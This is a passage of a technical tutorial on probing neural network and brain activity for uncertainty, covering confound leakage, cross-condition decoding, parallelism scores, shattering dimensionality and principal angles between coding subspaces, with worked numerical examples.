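This correction removes only linear effects. Over the eight probabilities in the table, the response of the unit tuned to p = 0.5 has a slope of zero, so the correction doesn't change its pattern, and the network still seems to encode uncertainty separately from p. An interaction between estimate and uncertainty can also remain. Fitting a flexible curve would remove the tuned unit's pattern, but Chyzhyk and colleagues warn that an overly flexible curve also fits chance variation and can remove the signal of interest.

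The correction also has to keep the training and test data separate. If a researcher fits the lines on the full dataset, the test cases help set the slopes. This leak can push scores below chance, although leaks usually raise them.

To see why, suppose wide forecasts are labeled +1 and narrow ones −1, and the estimate follows this label perfectly. After regression on the full dataset, each unit's corrected activity has zero correlation with the estimate, and so with the label. The products of label and corrected activity therefore sum to zero over all cases. If one unit happens to be slightly more active for wide forecasts in the training data, so that the products there sum to +3, the products in the test data must sum to −3. The probe learns that high activity goes with a wide spread, but the opposite is true in the test data. When Snoek and colleagues simulated 1,000 features of pure noise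 with a confound that matched the label perfectly, their classifier got 0 percent right, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The remedy is to fit the lines on the training data alone and apply the same intercepts and slopes to the test data. In the simulations, this returned the score to 50 percent, and in the brain scans it raised scores from at or below chance to modestly above it. *Confound Removal and Normalization in Practice* also found that this method gave better estimates of performance on new data. Snoek and colleagues suspect that the older method may explain a 2013 result in which correcting for reaction time removed all evidence that brain scans showed which rule a person was following.

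Even the corrected procedure can leak information if the probe is non-linear. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, tested this by treating the label itself as the confound, so that removing it should have left nothing to predict. On data about bank customers, a small decision tree instead improved from an AUC of 0.75 to 0.98. Many features take only a few distinct values, so a tree can detect when a tiny amount has been subtracted from every case in one class. If a value of 5 becomes 4.997 in one class and stays at 5 in the other, a threshold between them separates the classes. Logistic regression, which is linear, got worse on their benchmark datasets, as expected. One check is to shuffle each feature before the correction, which destroys any real signal. The tree still scored 0.99 on shuffled bank data, so the correction must have supplied the information. Finding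 no leak with this check is less conclusive, because ordinary shuffling missed a leak in another of their simulations.

The simplest remedy is to restrict the range of estimates, for example to forecasts of 25 °C. This needs no model of how the estimate and uncertainty are related, but it uses few of the cases and doesn't test other temperatures. It fails for yes/no outcomes, because the variance ranges only from 0.24 to 0.25 when p is between 0.4 and 0.6, which leaves hardly any variation in uncertainty to decode.

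### Which uncertainty to decode

Suppose a model forecasts 15 °C and the temperature turns out to be 21 °C. The correct posterior (the belief that Bayes' rule yields from the data) has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, but the model is overconfident, and its sampled forecasts have a standard deviation of only 1 degree. The forecast is moderately uncertain if we measure uncertainty by the correct posterior, fairly certain if we use the model's samples, and very uncertain if we use the error of 6 degrees. Probes trained to predict these three measures support different claims.

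Researchers can compute the correct posterior only if they know how the data were generated. If a probe can decode this posterior from the network's activations, that suggests the network tracks the uncertainty an ideal forecaster would have, although the probe may be relying on a property of the input that determines the posterior, such as how noisy the series is. If the probe fails, the network may still encode its own, mistaken uncertainty.

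The spread of the model's samples measures that uncertainty more directly. With the 100 samples per series that Piskorz and colleagues drew, a standard deviation would be accurate to about 7 percent if the forecasts followed a bell curve, compared with about 24 percent for ten samples. If the forecasts are skewed, chance errors in the mean and the spread are correlated, so it is safer to calculate each from a separate half of the samples. Spread also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the token probabilities after the last layer, so changing it changes the label but not the activity at the end of the prompt.

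Output entropy can be calculated without sampling, but there are many versions of it. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) reports entropy over the whole vocabulary, over only the most likely tokens, and over the answer options after adding up variants such as "A", "A." and "a". Entropy over the whole vocabulary mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about how to write it. With only two answer options, entropy is a function of p, which is the same problem as with yes/no questions. With four, a top probability of 0.7 gives 0.88 bits of entropy if one other option has the remaining 0.3, or 1.36 bits if the other three share it equally. Decoding entropy from the last layer shows little, because the activity there determines the token probabilities and therefore the entropy. Decoding it from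 earlier layers is more informative.

Users care about observed error, but it is a poor label for the model's confidence. It marks confident mistakes as uncertain and lucky guesses as certain, which is why some studies cross correctness with confidence. A single outcome is also a noisy measure of confidence. If a model is right 80 percent of the time on half the questions and 60 percent on the rest, a probe that perfectly identifies which half each question belongs to would predict correct answers with an AUC of only 0.62. Probe quality also depends on how answers are graded. Srey and colleagues compared training labels based on word overlap with a reference answer, an automatic measure of agreement in meaning, and another language model's judgement. The language model's labels consistently gave the best probes.

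Moore and colleagues used another target, *human* uncertainty, which they measured by how much people's answers to the same question differed and how long they took to answer. If a probe can predict this, the network's activity tracks which questions people find hard, whether or not the model is also uncertain about them.

### Nuisance variables

Variables other than the estimate can also be confounded with uncertainty. Prompt length is one, since a longer series contains more evidence and usually leaves less uncertainty. Studies can compare prompts of equal length or cross length with the other variables. Moore and colleagues processed prompts in batches of equal length to avoid filler tokens that could disturb the probabilities, but uncertain prompts could still be longer on average.

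If questions about medicine are mostly uncertain and questions about geography mostly certain, a probe can predict uncertainty by recognising the topic. When a variable has distinct categories, Chyzhyk and colleagues recommend using different categories for training and testing. A probe trained on medicine and geography would then be tested only on other topics, such as history and sport.

Difficulty is harder to control for because it often causes uncertainty, so holding it completely fixed might remove the variable under study. A better approach is to produce the same uncertainty in different ways, for example with a short, steady series and a longer, noisier one, and check that the probe gives the same output for both.

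Dividing activity by its norm (the length of the vector) needs similar care because it can remove information about uncertainty. The population code's spike counts of 4, 8, 4 and 1, 2, 1, for example, become identical. If a probe works on raw activity but fails after normalization, the network may encode uncertainty in its overall response strength, so the failure is not a reason to dismiss the result on raw activity.

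### A small crossed design

Here is a design for a language model that continues series of temperatures. The researcher generates 40 random patterns of 10 readings and 40 of 40 readings, then shifts and stretches each pattern to have every combination of three means and three standard deviations. That makes 720 series:

| Standard deviation of readings | Mean 20 °C | Mean 25 °C | Mean 30 °C | Total |
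|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 40 short, 40 long | 40 short, 40 long | 40 short, 40 long | 240 |
| 2 degrees | 40 short, 40 long | 40 short, 40 long | 40 short, 40 long | 240 |
| 3 degrees | 40 short, 40 long | 40 short, 40 long | 40 short, 40 long | 240 |
| Total | 240 | 240 | 240 | 720 |

Mean, spread and length are uncorrelated. If no pattern has a reading more than 3.3 standard deviations from its mean, every reading lies between 10 and 40 °C. The readings then all have the same number of digits when written to one decimal place, so hotter or more variable series don't produce longer prompts. Each pattern appears in nine versions, which should all go in either the training data or the test data.

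The table balances the spread of the *readings*, which is close to the correct uncertainty about the next reading. The model's own uncertainty may be less balanced. Suppose its sampled forecasts scatter more at higher temperatures, and the third of the series with the widest scatter includes 50 with a mean of 20 °C, 80 with a mean of 25 °C and 110 with a mean of 30 °C. Estimate and uncertainty are then correlated again for a probe of the model's own spread, and equalizing the counts within that third would leave only 50 series at each temperature.

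## Training a probe at one level and testing it at another

Cross-condition decoding takes little more work than ordinary decoding when the inputs are balanced, as these 720 series are. Suppose a researcher has recorded a language model's activity at the end of each series and wants to know whether an uncertainty probe trained at 20 °C still works at 25 and 30 °C. For simplicity, the probe only has to distinguish wide series (a standard deviation of 3 degrees) from narrow ones (1 degree).

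1. Split the 80 patterns into five groups of 16 and set one group aside.
2. Train the probe at 20 °C on the wide and narrow versions of the other 64 patterns, which makes 128 series.
3. Keep the weights and the constant fixed, and score the probe on the 16 remaining patterns at 20, 25 and 30 °C separately.
4. Repeat with each group set aside in turn, and average the five scores at each temperature.
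5. Do the same for probes trained at 25 °C and at 30 °C.

The scores form a matrix with a row for each training level and a column for each test level. These invented AUCs are for a network whose uncertainty direction turns by 40 degrees with each 5 °C step:

| | Tested at 20 °C | Tested at 25 °C | Tested at 30 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 20 °C | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Trained at 25 °C | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
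| Trained at 30 °C | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The diagonal measures ordinary decoding at a single level, and the other cells measure transfer. Their average of 0.85 obscures the poor transfer between 20 and 30 °C, so it's worth publishing the whole matrix. When the probe is trained at two levels and tested at the third, the result also depends on which level is held out, because interpolation is easier than extrapolation here. If the probe's weights follow the average of the two training directions, training at 20 and 30 °C gives an AUC of 0.98 at 25 °C, but training at 20 and 25 °C gives only 0.86 at 30 °C.

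The researcher can also test the estimate across uncertainty levels by training a probe to tell a mean of 20 °C from a mean of 30 °C among the narrow series, then testing it among the wider ones. The two directions can give different results, so a study needs to report both.

The population code shows how to read such a matrix. Take the three neurons with preferred temperatures of 11, 15 and 19 °C, and a probe that subtracts the first neuron's count from the third's. With a standard deviation of 1, its output averages 0 for forecasts of 15 °C and 4 for forecasts of 16 °C. With a standard deviation of 2, the averages are 0 and 1. The noise shrinks as well, but only by half, so the AUCs are:

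| | Tested at SD 1 | Tested at SD 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained at SD 1 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Trained at SD 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 |

The right comparison for an off-diagonal score is the diagonal score in the same *column*, because both probes are tested at the same level. In the top row, the probe scores 0.69 at the wider spread, and a probe trained at that spread also scores 0.69. Nothing is lost in transfer, and the score drops along the row because the information is weaker at the wider spread.

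### Cross-condition generalisation performance

The usual summary of such a matrix comes from Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. They trained two monkeys on a task with four images. For each image the monkey had to either release a button or keep holding it, and correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. After every 50 to 70 trials, the correct action for all four images reversed without a signal, so the monkeys had to keep track of a hidden *context*, meaning which set of rules applied. The task had eight conditions, one for each image in each context.

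The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. They tested all 35 *dichotomies*, the ways to divide the eight conditions into two groups of four. One divides the conditions by context, one by action and one by whether a reward follows. Most of the rest have no obvious meaning.

Cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) is the average accuracy of a linear classifier on conditions held out of its training. Bernardi and colleagues trained on three conditions from each side of a dichotomy, tested on the remaining one from each side, and averaged over all 16 choices of test conditions. They call a variable *abstract* if its CCGP differs significantly from the CCGP expected if the conditions were at random locations in activity space.

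In ordinary cross-validation, the held-out trials come from the same eight conditions as the training trials. A classifier can then do well by learning where each condition lies, even if the four conditions on one side have nothing in common. This happened in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex after the image appeared, where ordinary decoding of context was about 90 percent accurate but CCGP was at chance. Ordinary accuracy can't distinguish this case from the anterior cingulate cortex, where it was also about 90 percent but CCGP was about 80 percent. The anterior cingulate results came from a 0.9-second window that ended just after the image appeared, before the neurons could respond to it.

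Learning can improve transfer between conditions without improving ordinary decoding. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* (Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues, 2026), monkeys learned that a colour determined which of two shapes would bring a reward, first with blue and green and later with pink and khaki as well. Decoding of the two contexts was equally accurate early and late in learning, but classifiers trained on one pair of colours and tested on the other improved until they were about as accurate as ordinary decoding.

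Bernardi and colleagues also report that CCGP for context was lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, by 0.07 to 0.11 depending on the area. Ordinary decoding accuracy also fell, by 0.05 to 0.07, but not significantly. The standard deviations of those drops were about 0.1, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for CCGP. This is some evidence that behaviour depends on the geometry and not just on whether the information is present, but the data don't establish that mistakes affect transfer more than they affect ordinary decoding.

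CCGP can be misleading as a test of independence because it averages over *every* choice of training conditions. Suppose there are four conditions, narrow and wide forecasts on cold and hot days, and the training set has one narrow and one wide condition. Two of the four possible choices hold the temperature fixed. The other two vary it along with spread, for example by training on narrow-cold against wide-hot and testing on narrow-hot against wide-cold. If temperature affects the activity more than spread does, that classifier mostly learns temperature and labels the test conditions the wrong way round. With little noise, a perfectly additive code with orthogonal directions would then score 1 on the first two choices and 0 on the others, for an average of 0.5. Training on three of four conditions per side reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. For estimate and uncertainty, it makes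 more sense to average only over splits with balanced training sets, as in the matrix above.

### Parallelism and shattering dimensionality

Bernardi and colleagues also introduced the *parallelism score*, which needs no classifier. It measures how nearly parallel a variable's coding directions are across conditions. To compute it for uncertainty, one takes the vector from the mean activity for narrow forecasts to the mean for wide ones at each temperature, scales each vector to length 1, and averages the cosines of the angles between all pairs. In the network whose direction turns by 40 degrees per step, the three cosines are 0.77, 0.77 and 0.17, so the score is 0.57.

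With eight conditions, there are 24 ways to pair the conditions on one side of a dichotomy with those on the other. Bernardi and colleagues compute the score for each pairing and keep the highest, to avoid assuming which one is correct. In a test of estimate and uncertainty, the correct pairing is known (wide at 20 °C goes with narrow at 20 °C), and searching over the others can only raise the score.

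A high parallelism score usually goes with a high CCGP, but they describe three possible exceptions. First, the test conditions may be much closer together than the training conditions, as with the population code at wide spreads, where the estimate direction stays the same but the separation halves. Second, noise that is stronger in some directions can pull the classifier's weights away from the line between the means. Third, the directions for the two variables may be oblique, so that the conditions form a parallelogram instead of a rectangle and the classifier's threshold is in the wrong place.

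The two scores are also on different scales. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave language models a text version of a similar task, with nonsense words in place of the images, and recorded hidden states just before each response. Fine-tuning on sequences from the task raised parallelism by about 33 percent and CCGP by about 13 percent. These percentages can't be compared directly because chance is about 0 for parallelism but 0.5 for CCGP. A 13 percent rise in CCGP from 0.60 to 0.68, for example, would nearly double its margin over chance.

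*Shattering dimensionality* is the average accuracy of ordinary linear decoding over all balanced dichotomies. It measures how many groupings of the conditions a linear readout could pick out, whether or not the groupings are meaningful. Our four conditions have three balanced dichotomies: narrow against wide, cold against hot, and a mixed one that groups narrow-cold with wide-hot and narrow-hot with wide-cold. In an additive code, the four means form a parallelogram, and the mixed dichotomy pairs opposite corners. The diagonals of a parallelogram cross, so no straight boundary can separate them, and a linear classifier gets at most three of the four conditions right. An interaction moves the corners so that the diagonals no longer meet, and the mixed dichotomy becomes decodable.

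High shattering dimensionality is therefore a sign of interactions, though it doesn't rule out good transfer. In the monkeys it was 0.70 to 0.75 before the image appeared and about 0.88 afterwards. Both figures are higher than an additive code with orthogonal directions would give at the same CCGP, yet several variables transferred well. Bernardi and colleagues also trained a small network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was even and whether it was greater than 4. In its last hidden layer, the average accuracy over all 35 dichotomies was 0.96, but only the two that the network had learned to report had a CCGP significantly above chance.

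With only four conditions, it would be simpler to report the accuracy for the mixed dichotomy alone, because the average also includes two scores unrelated to the interaction.

### When the output shifts with the estimate

Parallelograms deserve a closer look, because AUC and accuracy can disagree completely about them. Return to the additive code with two units, in which each degree of estimate raises the first unit by 1 and each degree of spread raises both units by 1. Use forecasts of 15 and 17 °C with standard deviations of 1 and 2 degrees, and give each unit independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.47. A probe trained at 15 °C weights the two units equally, because that is the direction in which spread moves the activity. Measured in standard deviations of its own noise, its average output is:

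| | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | 0 | 3 |
| 17 °C | 3 | 6 |

The probe ranks wide forecasts above narrow ones equally well at both temperatures, with an AUC of 0.98. The threshold it learned in training, 1.5, classifies 93 percent of forecasts correctly at 15 °C. At 17 °C the same threshold labels nearly everything wide, including 93 percent of the narrow forecasts, and accuracy drops to 53 percent. Pooling the forecasts from both temperatures before computing the AUC lowers it to 0.87, because the probe can't distinguish a narrow forecast at 17 °C from a wide one at 15 °C.

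All of these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The AUC at each level shows that the uncertainty direction hasn't changed. The accuracy at a fixed threshold is closer to what someone using an uncertainty monitor would get. Subtracting the average activity at each temperature as a preprocessing step removes the shift and returns accuracy to 93 percent. That is fine for studying the geometry, but a monitor in use would need the estimate to make the same correction.

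Low accuracy here also doesn't rule out an invariant readout. The second unit responds to spread but not to temperature, and a probe trained at both temperatures would put most of its weight on that unit. Training only at 15 °C gives the probe no evidence that the first unit is unreliable. Cross-condition decoding tests whether a readout learned at one level works at another, which is a stricter requirement than that some readout works at all levels.

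For probes that predict a number, correlation has the same limitation as AUC. A probe for the standard deviation in this two-unit code, trained at 15 °C and tested at 17 °C, would predict values that correlate perfectly with the true ones, apart from noise, but are all 1 degree too high. It is better to fit a line,

predicted value = intercept + slope × true value

and report its slope together with the bias, the average difference between predicted and true values. Here the slope is 1 and the bias is 1 degree.

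In the population code, a probe trained for the estimate at a standard deviation of 1 weights each neuron by its preferred temperature minus 15 °C. At a standard deviation of 2, the counts are a quarter as large, so the probe predicts 16 °C when the estimate is 19 °C, and 14 °C when it is 11 °C. Over a range centred on 15 °C, the correlation is perfect and the bias is zero, so neither shows the error, but the slope is only 0.25. Regularisation and noise also flatten slopes, so we should compare the slope at the test level with that of a probe trained there.

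### From angles to scores

To find how far a coding direction can turn before transfer fails, let the uncertainty direction be u + n at one temperature and u − n at another, where u is the average of the two directions and n is half their difference. Any two vectors can be written this way. The vector n is zero in an additive code and proportional to c in the model with an interaction.

If the two directions have the same length L, then u and n are at right angles. This gives |u + n|² = |u − n|² = |u|² + |n|² = L², and the dot product of the two directions is |u|² − |n|². The cosine of the angle between them is therefore

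cosine = (|u|² − |n|²) / (|u|² + |n|²)

Now suppose that the noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction, with standard deviation σ. The best weights at the first temperature then lie along u + n. Define the *separation* as the difference between the probe's average outputs for wide and narrow forecasts, divided by the standard deviation of its output. At the first temperature it is L/σ. At the second, the same weights pick up only the part of u − n that lies along u + n, so

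transfer separation = within-level separation × cosine

If the outputs follow bell curves, the difference between two random outputs has a standard deviation √2 times as large as a single output, and the AUC is Φ(separation/√2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The columns in this table give the within-level separation:

| Cosine | Separation 1 | Separation 3 | Separation 10 |
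|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (within a level) | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −0.5 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.00 |

Two directions with a cosine of 0.2 are 78 degrees apart, which most people would call nearly orthogonal. Yet with a separation of 10, a probe trained at one level still reaches an AUC of 0.92 at the other. So good transfer isn't evidence that two levels share a direction, at least when the signal is strong. Signals this strong are especially likely in artificial networks, which often have no noise apart from the variation among inputs.

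We can also use the formula to estimate the cosine from measured AUCs. AUCs of 0.98 within a level and 0.86 across levels correspond to separations of about 3 and 1.5, which imply a cosine of about 0.5. This method fails when the within-level AUC is too close to 1 to give a reliable estimate of the separation. If the levels differ in signal strength, the within-level separation should come from the test level, for the same reason as before.

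Real noise is rarely isotropic, and a good classifier gives less weight to noisy directions. The formula still holds for such a classifier if the noise is the same at both levels, but the cosine must be measured after rescaling the activity to make the noise isotropic. Two directions can be orthogonal in the raw activity and well aligned after rescaling, or the reverse. This is one reason a measured angle and a transfer score may seem to conflict.

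The table also explains how transfer can fall below chance. Wójcik and colleagues found this for colour alone when they simulated neurons that respond only to the combination of colour and shape that predicts a reward. In such a code u is zero, and only the interaction remains. The difference in activity between blue and green therefore reverses sign when the shape changes from a square to a diamond, so the cosine is −1. For simulated neurons with randomly mixed responses, transfer was at chance.

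Johnston and colleagues derive a closely related formula from the picture of a rectangle with displaced corners, which they apply to the value of gambles on the left and right of the screen. The *linear distance* d_L is the length of the rectangle's value side, and the *nonlinear distance* d_N is the distance that the displacements add between two corners. If the displacements are at right angles to the rectangle and to each other, the cosine between the value directions on the two sides is

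cosine = d_L² / (d_L² + d_N²)

This is the same cosine as before, with |u|² = d_L² + d_N²/2 and |n|² = d_N²/2. Half of the squared nonlinear distance goes into the shared direction u because random displacements also slightly change the average effect of value.

For a classifier that places its boundary halfway between the two training means, the predicted error rate on the untrained side is

error = Φ(−d_L² / (2σ√(d_L² + d_N²)))

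Suppose the linear distance is 3 noise standard deviations. Without displacements, the AUC is 0.98 both within a side and across sides. If the nonlinear distance is also 3, the AUC rises to almost 1 within a side but falls to 0.93 across sides. Because the interaction improves ordinary decoding while worsening transfer, testing only ordinary decoding would be misleading.

Johnston and colleagues estimated these distances from their recordings and compared the predicted error rates with those of actual classifiers trained to tell high from low values on the left and tested on the right. The predicted and actual error rates were nearly identical in all five brain regions. Because the distances and the noise came from the same recordings, this comparison is a check that the simple geometry captures what matters for transfer, not a test of predictions about new data. The theory also can't account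 for a probe that reverses, because its cosine can't be negative.

### A ring that defeats the probe

A code can carry uncertainty perfectly and still fail every one of these tests. Suppose two units represent a forecast of wind direction as a point on a plane. The angle gives the direction, and the distance from the centre gives the precision: 2 for narrow forecasts and 1 for wide ones. A researcher trains a probe on forecasts of north wind, where narrow forecasts give an output of 2 and wide ones an output of 1, and the threshold between them is 1.5. With noise that makes the separation 3, the probe does this at other directions:

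| Forecast | Output if narrow | Output if wide | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| North-east | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| East | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| South | −2 | −1 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The cosine between the uncertainty directions equals the cosine of the angle between the two winds, so the probe's signal vanishes at 90 degrees and reverses at 180. Accuracy is 0.50 for both east and south, because every output is below the threshold and the probe classifies every forecast as wide. Only the AUC distinguishes the absent signal at east from the reversed signal at south.

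A nonlinear readout can recover the uncertainty from this code. Apart from noise, the sum of the squared activities is 4 for narrow forecasts and 1 for wide ones, whatever the wind direction. A linear probe for uncertainty doesn't transfer across wind directions, but a probe that tells north from south at one level of precision also works at the other, since its outputs are 2 and −2 for narrow forecasts and 1 and −1 for wide ones, with a threshold at 0.

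Explaining a score below 0.5 requires evidence beyond the score itself. In the yes/no example, the reversal came from a code for the probability alone. Here the network does encode precision separately, in the sense that radius and angle can vary independently, but not along a fixed direction.

A small change in the code rescues the linear probe. Imagine many neurons with preferred wind directions φ spaced evenly around the compass, each firing at a rate of

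g × (1 + cos(θ − φ))

where θ is the forecast direction and g is larger for more precise forecasts. Now g scales the whole response, including the part that doesn't depend on direction, and the total firing rate gives the precision just as in the population code. The cosine between the uncertainty directions for two winds an angle θ apart becomes (1 + ½ cos θ)/1.5, which is 0.67 at 90 degrees and 0.33 at 180. With a separation of 3 and isotropic noise, a probe trained on north wind would have an AUC of 0.92 for east and 0.76 for south. If g scaled only the cosine, and the baseline stayed fixed, we would be back to the ring.

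### Training on one variable and scoring on another

In *cross-variable* decoding, a researcher might train a probe to tell wide from narrow forecasts, then test whether its outputs also separate hot from cold. The probe from the two-unit code would separate 17 °C from 15 °C with an AUC of 0.87, the same as its pooled AUC for uncertainty, though its AUC for uncertainty at each temperature was 0.98. A probe can decode uncertainty well across conditions and still depend heavily on the estimate, so both tests are worth running.

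In *Abstract perceptual choice signals during action-linked decisions in the human brain*, Sandhaeger, Omejc and colleagues (2023) measured the magnetic fields that brain activity produces (magnetoencephalography). People judged whether a cloud of moving dots contained a consistent downward drift, and answered yes or no with the left or right hand. They learned which hand meant yes before the dots appeared in half of the trials, and afterwards in the other half. The researchers trained a model to decode the choice in one kind of trial and tested it in the other (cross-condition decoding). They also tested whether a model trained to decode the choice could decode the stimulus or the hand (cross-variable decoding).

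They calculated how much transfer to expect if the two patterns differed only in signal-to-noise ratio. This benchmark matters because their measure is a kind of squared distance, not an accuracy. If one pattern is twice as strong as the other, the squared distances might be 4 and 1 within conditions, and a perfect match would give 2 across them. Transfer of the choice between the two kinds of trial was never significantly below the benchmark. Transfer between choice and stimulus, and between choice and hand, was far below it, and the patterns were nearly orthogonal. A non-significant difference can't prove that two codes are identical, but the same method did detect differences in the other comparisons, which makes the result more convincing.

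When a study describes a cross-variable test as CCGP, it is easy to overlook that the labels in the test data need to be unrelated. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position and gaze* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings of 726 neurons in 21 people with epilepsy while they played a video game, using a joystick to chase one or two fleeing prey around a screen. The researchers trained a linear classifier to tell from the neurons whether the player's avatar was on the left or the right, then tested it on the position of the prey. It was right 73 percent of the time for the prey that the player eventually caught, and 32 percent for the other prey. A classifier trained on the position of the caught prey was right 26 percent of the time for the other prey. Both low scores were significantly below chance.

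Chericoni and colleagues conclude that the hippocampus uses a shared left–right axis for the player and the chosen prey, and a reversed one for the unchosen prey. Such a reversal is possible, as the ring shows, but the classifier was trained and tested on the same recordings, sorted once by the player's position and once by the prey's. A player chasing a prey is often on the same side of the screen as that prey, so even neurons that encoded only the player's own position would give a score above 50 percent for the chosen prey. If the unchosen prey tended to be on the opposite side, which is plausible for an animal programmed to flee, the same neurons would give a score below 50 percent for it.

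A separate regression that included all the positions at once provides evidence that 19 percent of the neurons track the unchosen prey. But the classifier used firing rates averaged by position, without correcting for the other positions. A more direct test would select moments so that the avatar and the prey are on the same side as often as on opposite sides, then check whether the scores stay near 73 and 32 percent.

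## Angles between coding directions and subspaces

A transfer score depends on how the coding directions are arranged and on how strong the signal is, so probes can transfer well even between directions 78 degrees apart. Researchers who want to know about the arrangement alone measure angles. For two directions a and b,

cos θ = (a·b) / (|a| |b|)

In the two-unit code with a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 1), the angle between a and b is 45 degrees, and its cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

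The sign of the cosine matters when a and b are directions for the same variable at two levels, because a negative cosine means the code partly reverses. For two different variables, the sign often depends on an arbitrary choice. If we describe uncertainty by its precision instead of its standard deviation, b changes sign and an angle of 45 degrees becomes 135 degrees. Researchers therefore often ignore the sign and report an angle between 0 and 90 degrees.

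The squared cosine of the angle between two directions is the share of the variance along one that also appears along the other. It is a half at 45 degrees and only 3 percent at 80 degrees, but 3 percent of a strong signal can still exceed a weak one. Suppose changes in the estimate produce a variance of 100 along a, and changes in uncertainty produce a variance of 2 along b. At 80 degrees, the estimate contributes a variance of 3 along b, so a readout along b would follow the estimate more than the uncertainty.

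### Principal angles

A variable may need more than one direction. The ring code for wind needs two dimensions, and in the population code the average activity follows a curve as the temperature changes, because different neurons are active at different temperatures. In such cases we have to compare *subspaces*, such as planes, instead of single directions.

The standard way to do this is with *principal angles*, which Huang, Qiu and Calderbank (2015), in *The Role of Principal Angles in Subspace Classification*, define step by step:

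1. Find the two vectors, one in each subspace, with the smallest angle between them. This is the first principal angle.
2. Do the same again, using only vectors at right angles to those already chosen in the same subspace. This gives the next angle.
3. Continue until the smaller subspace has no dimensions left.

A single matrix calculation gives all the principal angles. Let the columns of U be an orthonormal basis of one subspace, meaning vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, and let the columns of V be an orthonormal basis of the other. Every unit vector in the first subspace has the form Ux, and every unit vector in the second has the form Vy, where x and y also have length 1. The cosine of the angle between them is xᵀ(UᵀV)y. Its largest possible value is, by definition, the largest *singular value* of UᵀV. The remaining singular values are the cosines of the other principal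 angles, so taking arccosines gives the angles.

For example, let e₁ to e₄ be the axes of a four-dimensional space. Let one plane contain e₁ and e₂, and let the other contain e₄ and the tilted vector cos 30°·e₁ + sin 30°·e₃. The only pair of basis vectors not at right angles is e₁ and the tilted vector, so UᵀV has cos 30° in one corner and zeros elsewhere. Its singular values are 0.87 and 0, so the principal angles are 30 and 90 degrees.

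There are several ways to summarise these angles, and they give different impressions:

| Principal angles | Smallest | Mean | Sum of squared cosines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° and 90° | 30° | 60° | 0.75 |
| 52° and 52° | 52° | 52° | 0.75 |
| 0° and 90° | 0° | 45° | 1 |
| 45° and 45° | 45° | 45° | 1 |

The codes in our example seem closely related if we look at the smallest angle between their planes, but mostly separate if we look at the mean angle. The sum of squared cosines is 0.75 out of a possible 2. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports only the mean when comparing training gradients in language models, and the mean alone can't distinguish the last two rows of the table.

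Those two rows are from Huang and colleagues, who simulated classifying noisy points by which of two planes they came from. With heavy noise, the two pairs of planes gave nearly the same error rate. As the noise shrank, the error fell faster for the planes at 45 and 45 degrees. The planes at 0 and 90 degrees share a line, and points near that line could belong to either plane.

If the estimate and the uncertainty can both move activity along the same line, no linear readout can tell which of them caused a movement along it. If both angles between the subspaces are 45 degrees, there is no shared line, and a linear readout can separate the two variables completely when there is little noise. Whether any angle is close to zero therefore matters more than whether all of them are close to 90 degrees.

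Two planes through the origin of a three-dimensional space always share a line, so the smallest angle between them is zero however the network encodes the estimate and its uncertainty. In general, subspaces with k and m dimensions in an n-dimensional space share at least k + m − n dimensions. This can matter even for a network with thousands of units, because researchers often reduce its activity to a few dimensions before comparing subspaces. If they reduce it to ten, two six-dimensional subspaces must share at least two dimensions. Even when the subspaces don't have to overlap, the angles expected by chance depend on k, m and n.

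### Coding directions and probe weights

A coding direction describes how activity changes with a variable. A probe's weights describe how to combine activity to recover that variable, and they can point in a very different direction. Many studies nevertheless treat the angle between two probes' weights as the angle between two codes.

Scaling b to length 1 in the earlier two-unit code gives a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 1)/√2. The second unit alone still gives the uncertainty, and the first minus the second still gives the estimate, so the weights that read each variable without interference from the other are (0, 1) and (1, −1). These weights are 135 degrees apart, although the coding directions are only 45 degrees apart. The angle between the uncertainty probe's weights and the estimate's coding direction is 90 degrees, but only because we chose the weights so that the estimate does not affect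 the probe's output.

Training usually produces something between these interference-free weights and the coding directions themselves. Suppose that the estimate and uncertainty vary independently with a variance of 1, and each unit has independent noise with variance σ². A common way to fit a linear probe is ridge regression, which adds a penalty λ on large weights:

w = (Cov(activity) + λI)⁻¹ Cov(activity, variable)

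Here Cov stands for covariance and I is the identity matrix. Noise adds σ² to the diagonal of the activity's covariance matrix and the penalty adds λ, so the result depends only on their sum:

| σ² + λ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.71 | 5 | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between the probes' weights | 135° | 125° | 90° | 55° | 45° |

The angle between the coding directions is 45 degrees in every column. With little noise and a small penalty, each probe can subtract one unit from the other to cancel the variable it should ignore. Subtraction also adds the noise of both units, so as the noise grows the weights move back towards the coding directions. When the noise reaches 0.71, the weights are exactly orthogonal, and a researcher could easily conclude by mistake that the coding directions are too. Miao and Ungar found a cosine of less than 0.04 between confidence and accuracy, but they also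 compared probe weights, so their result would be weak evidence about the coding directions even if both probes had used the same prompt.

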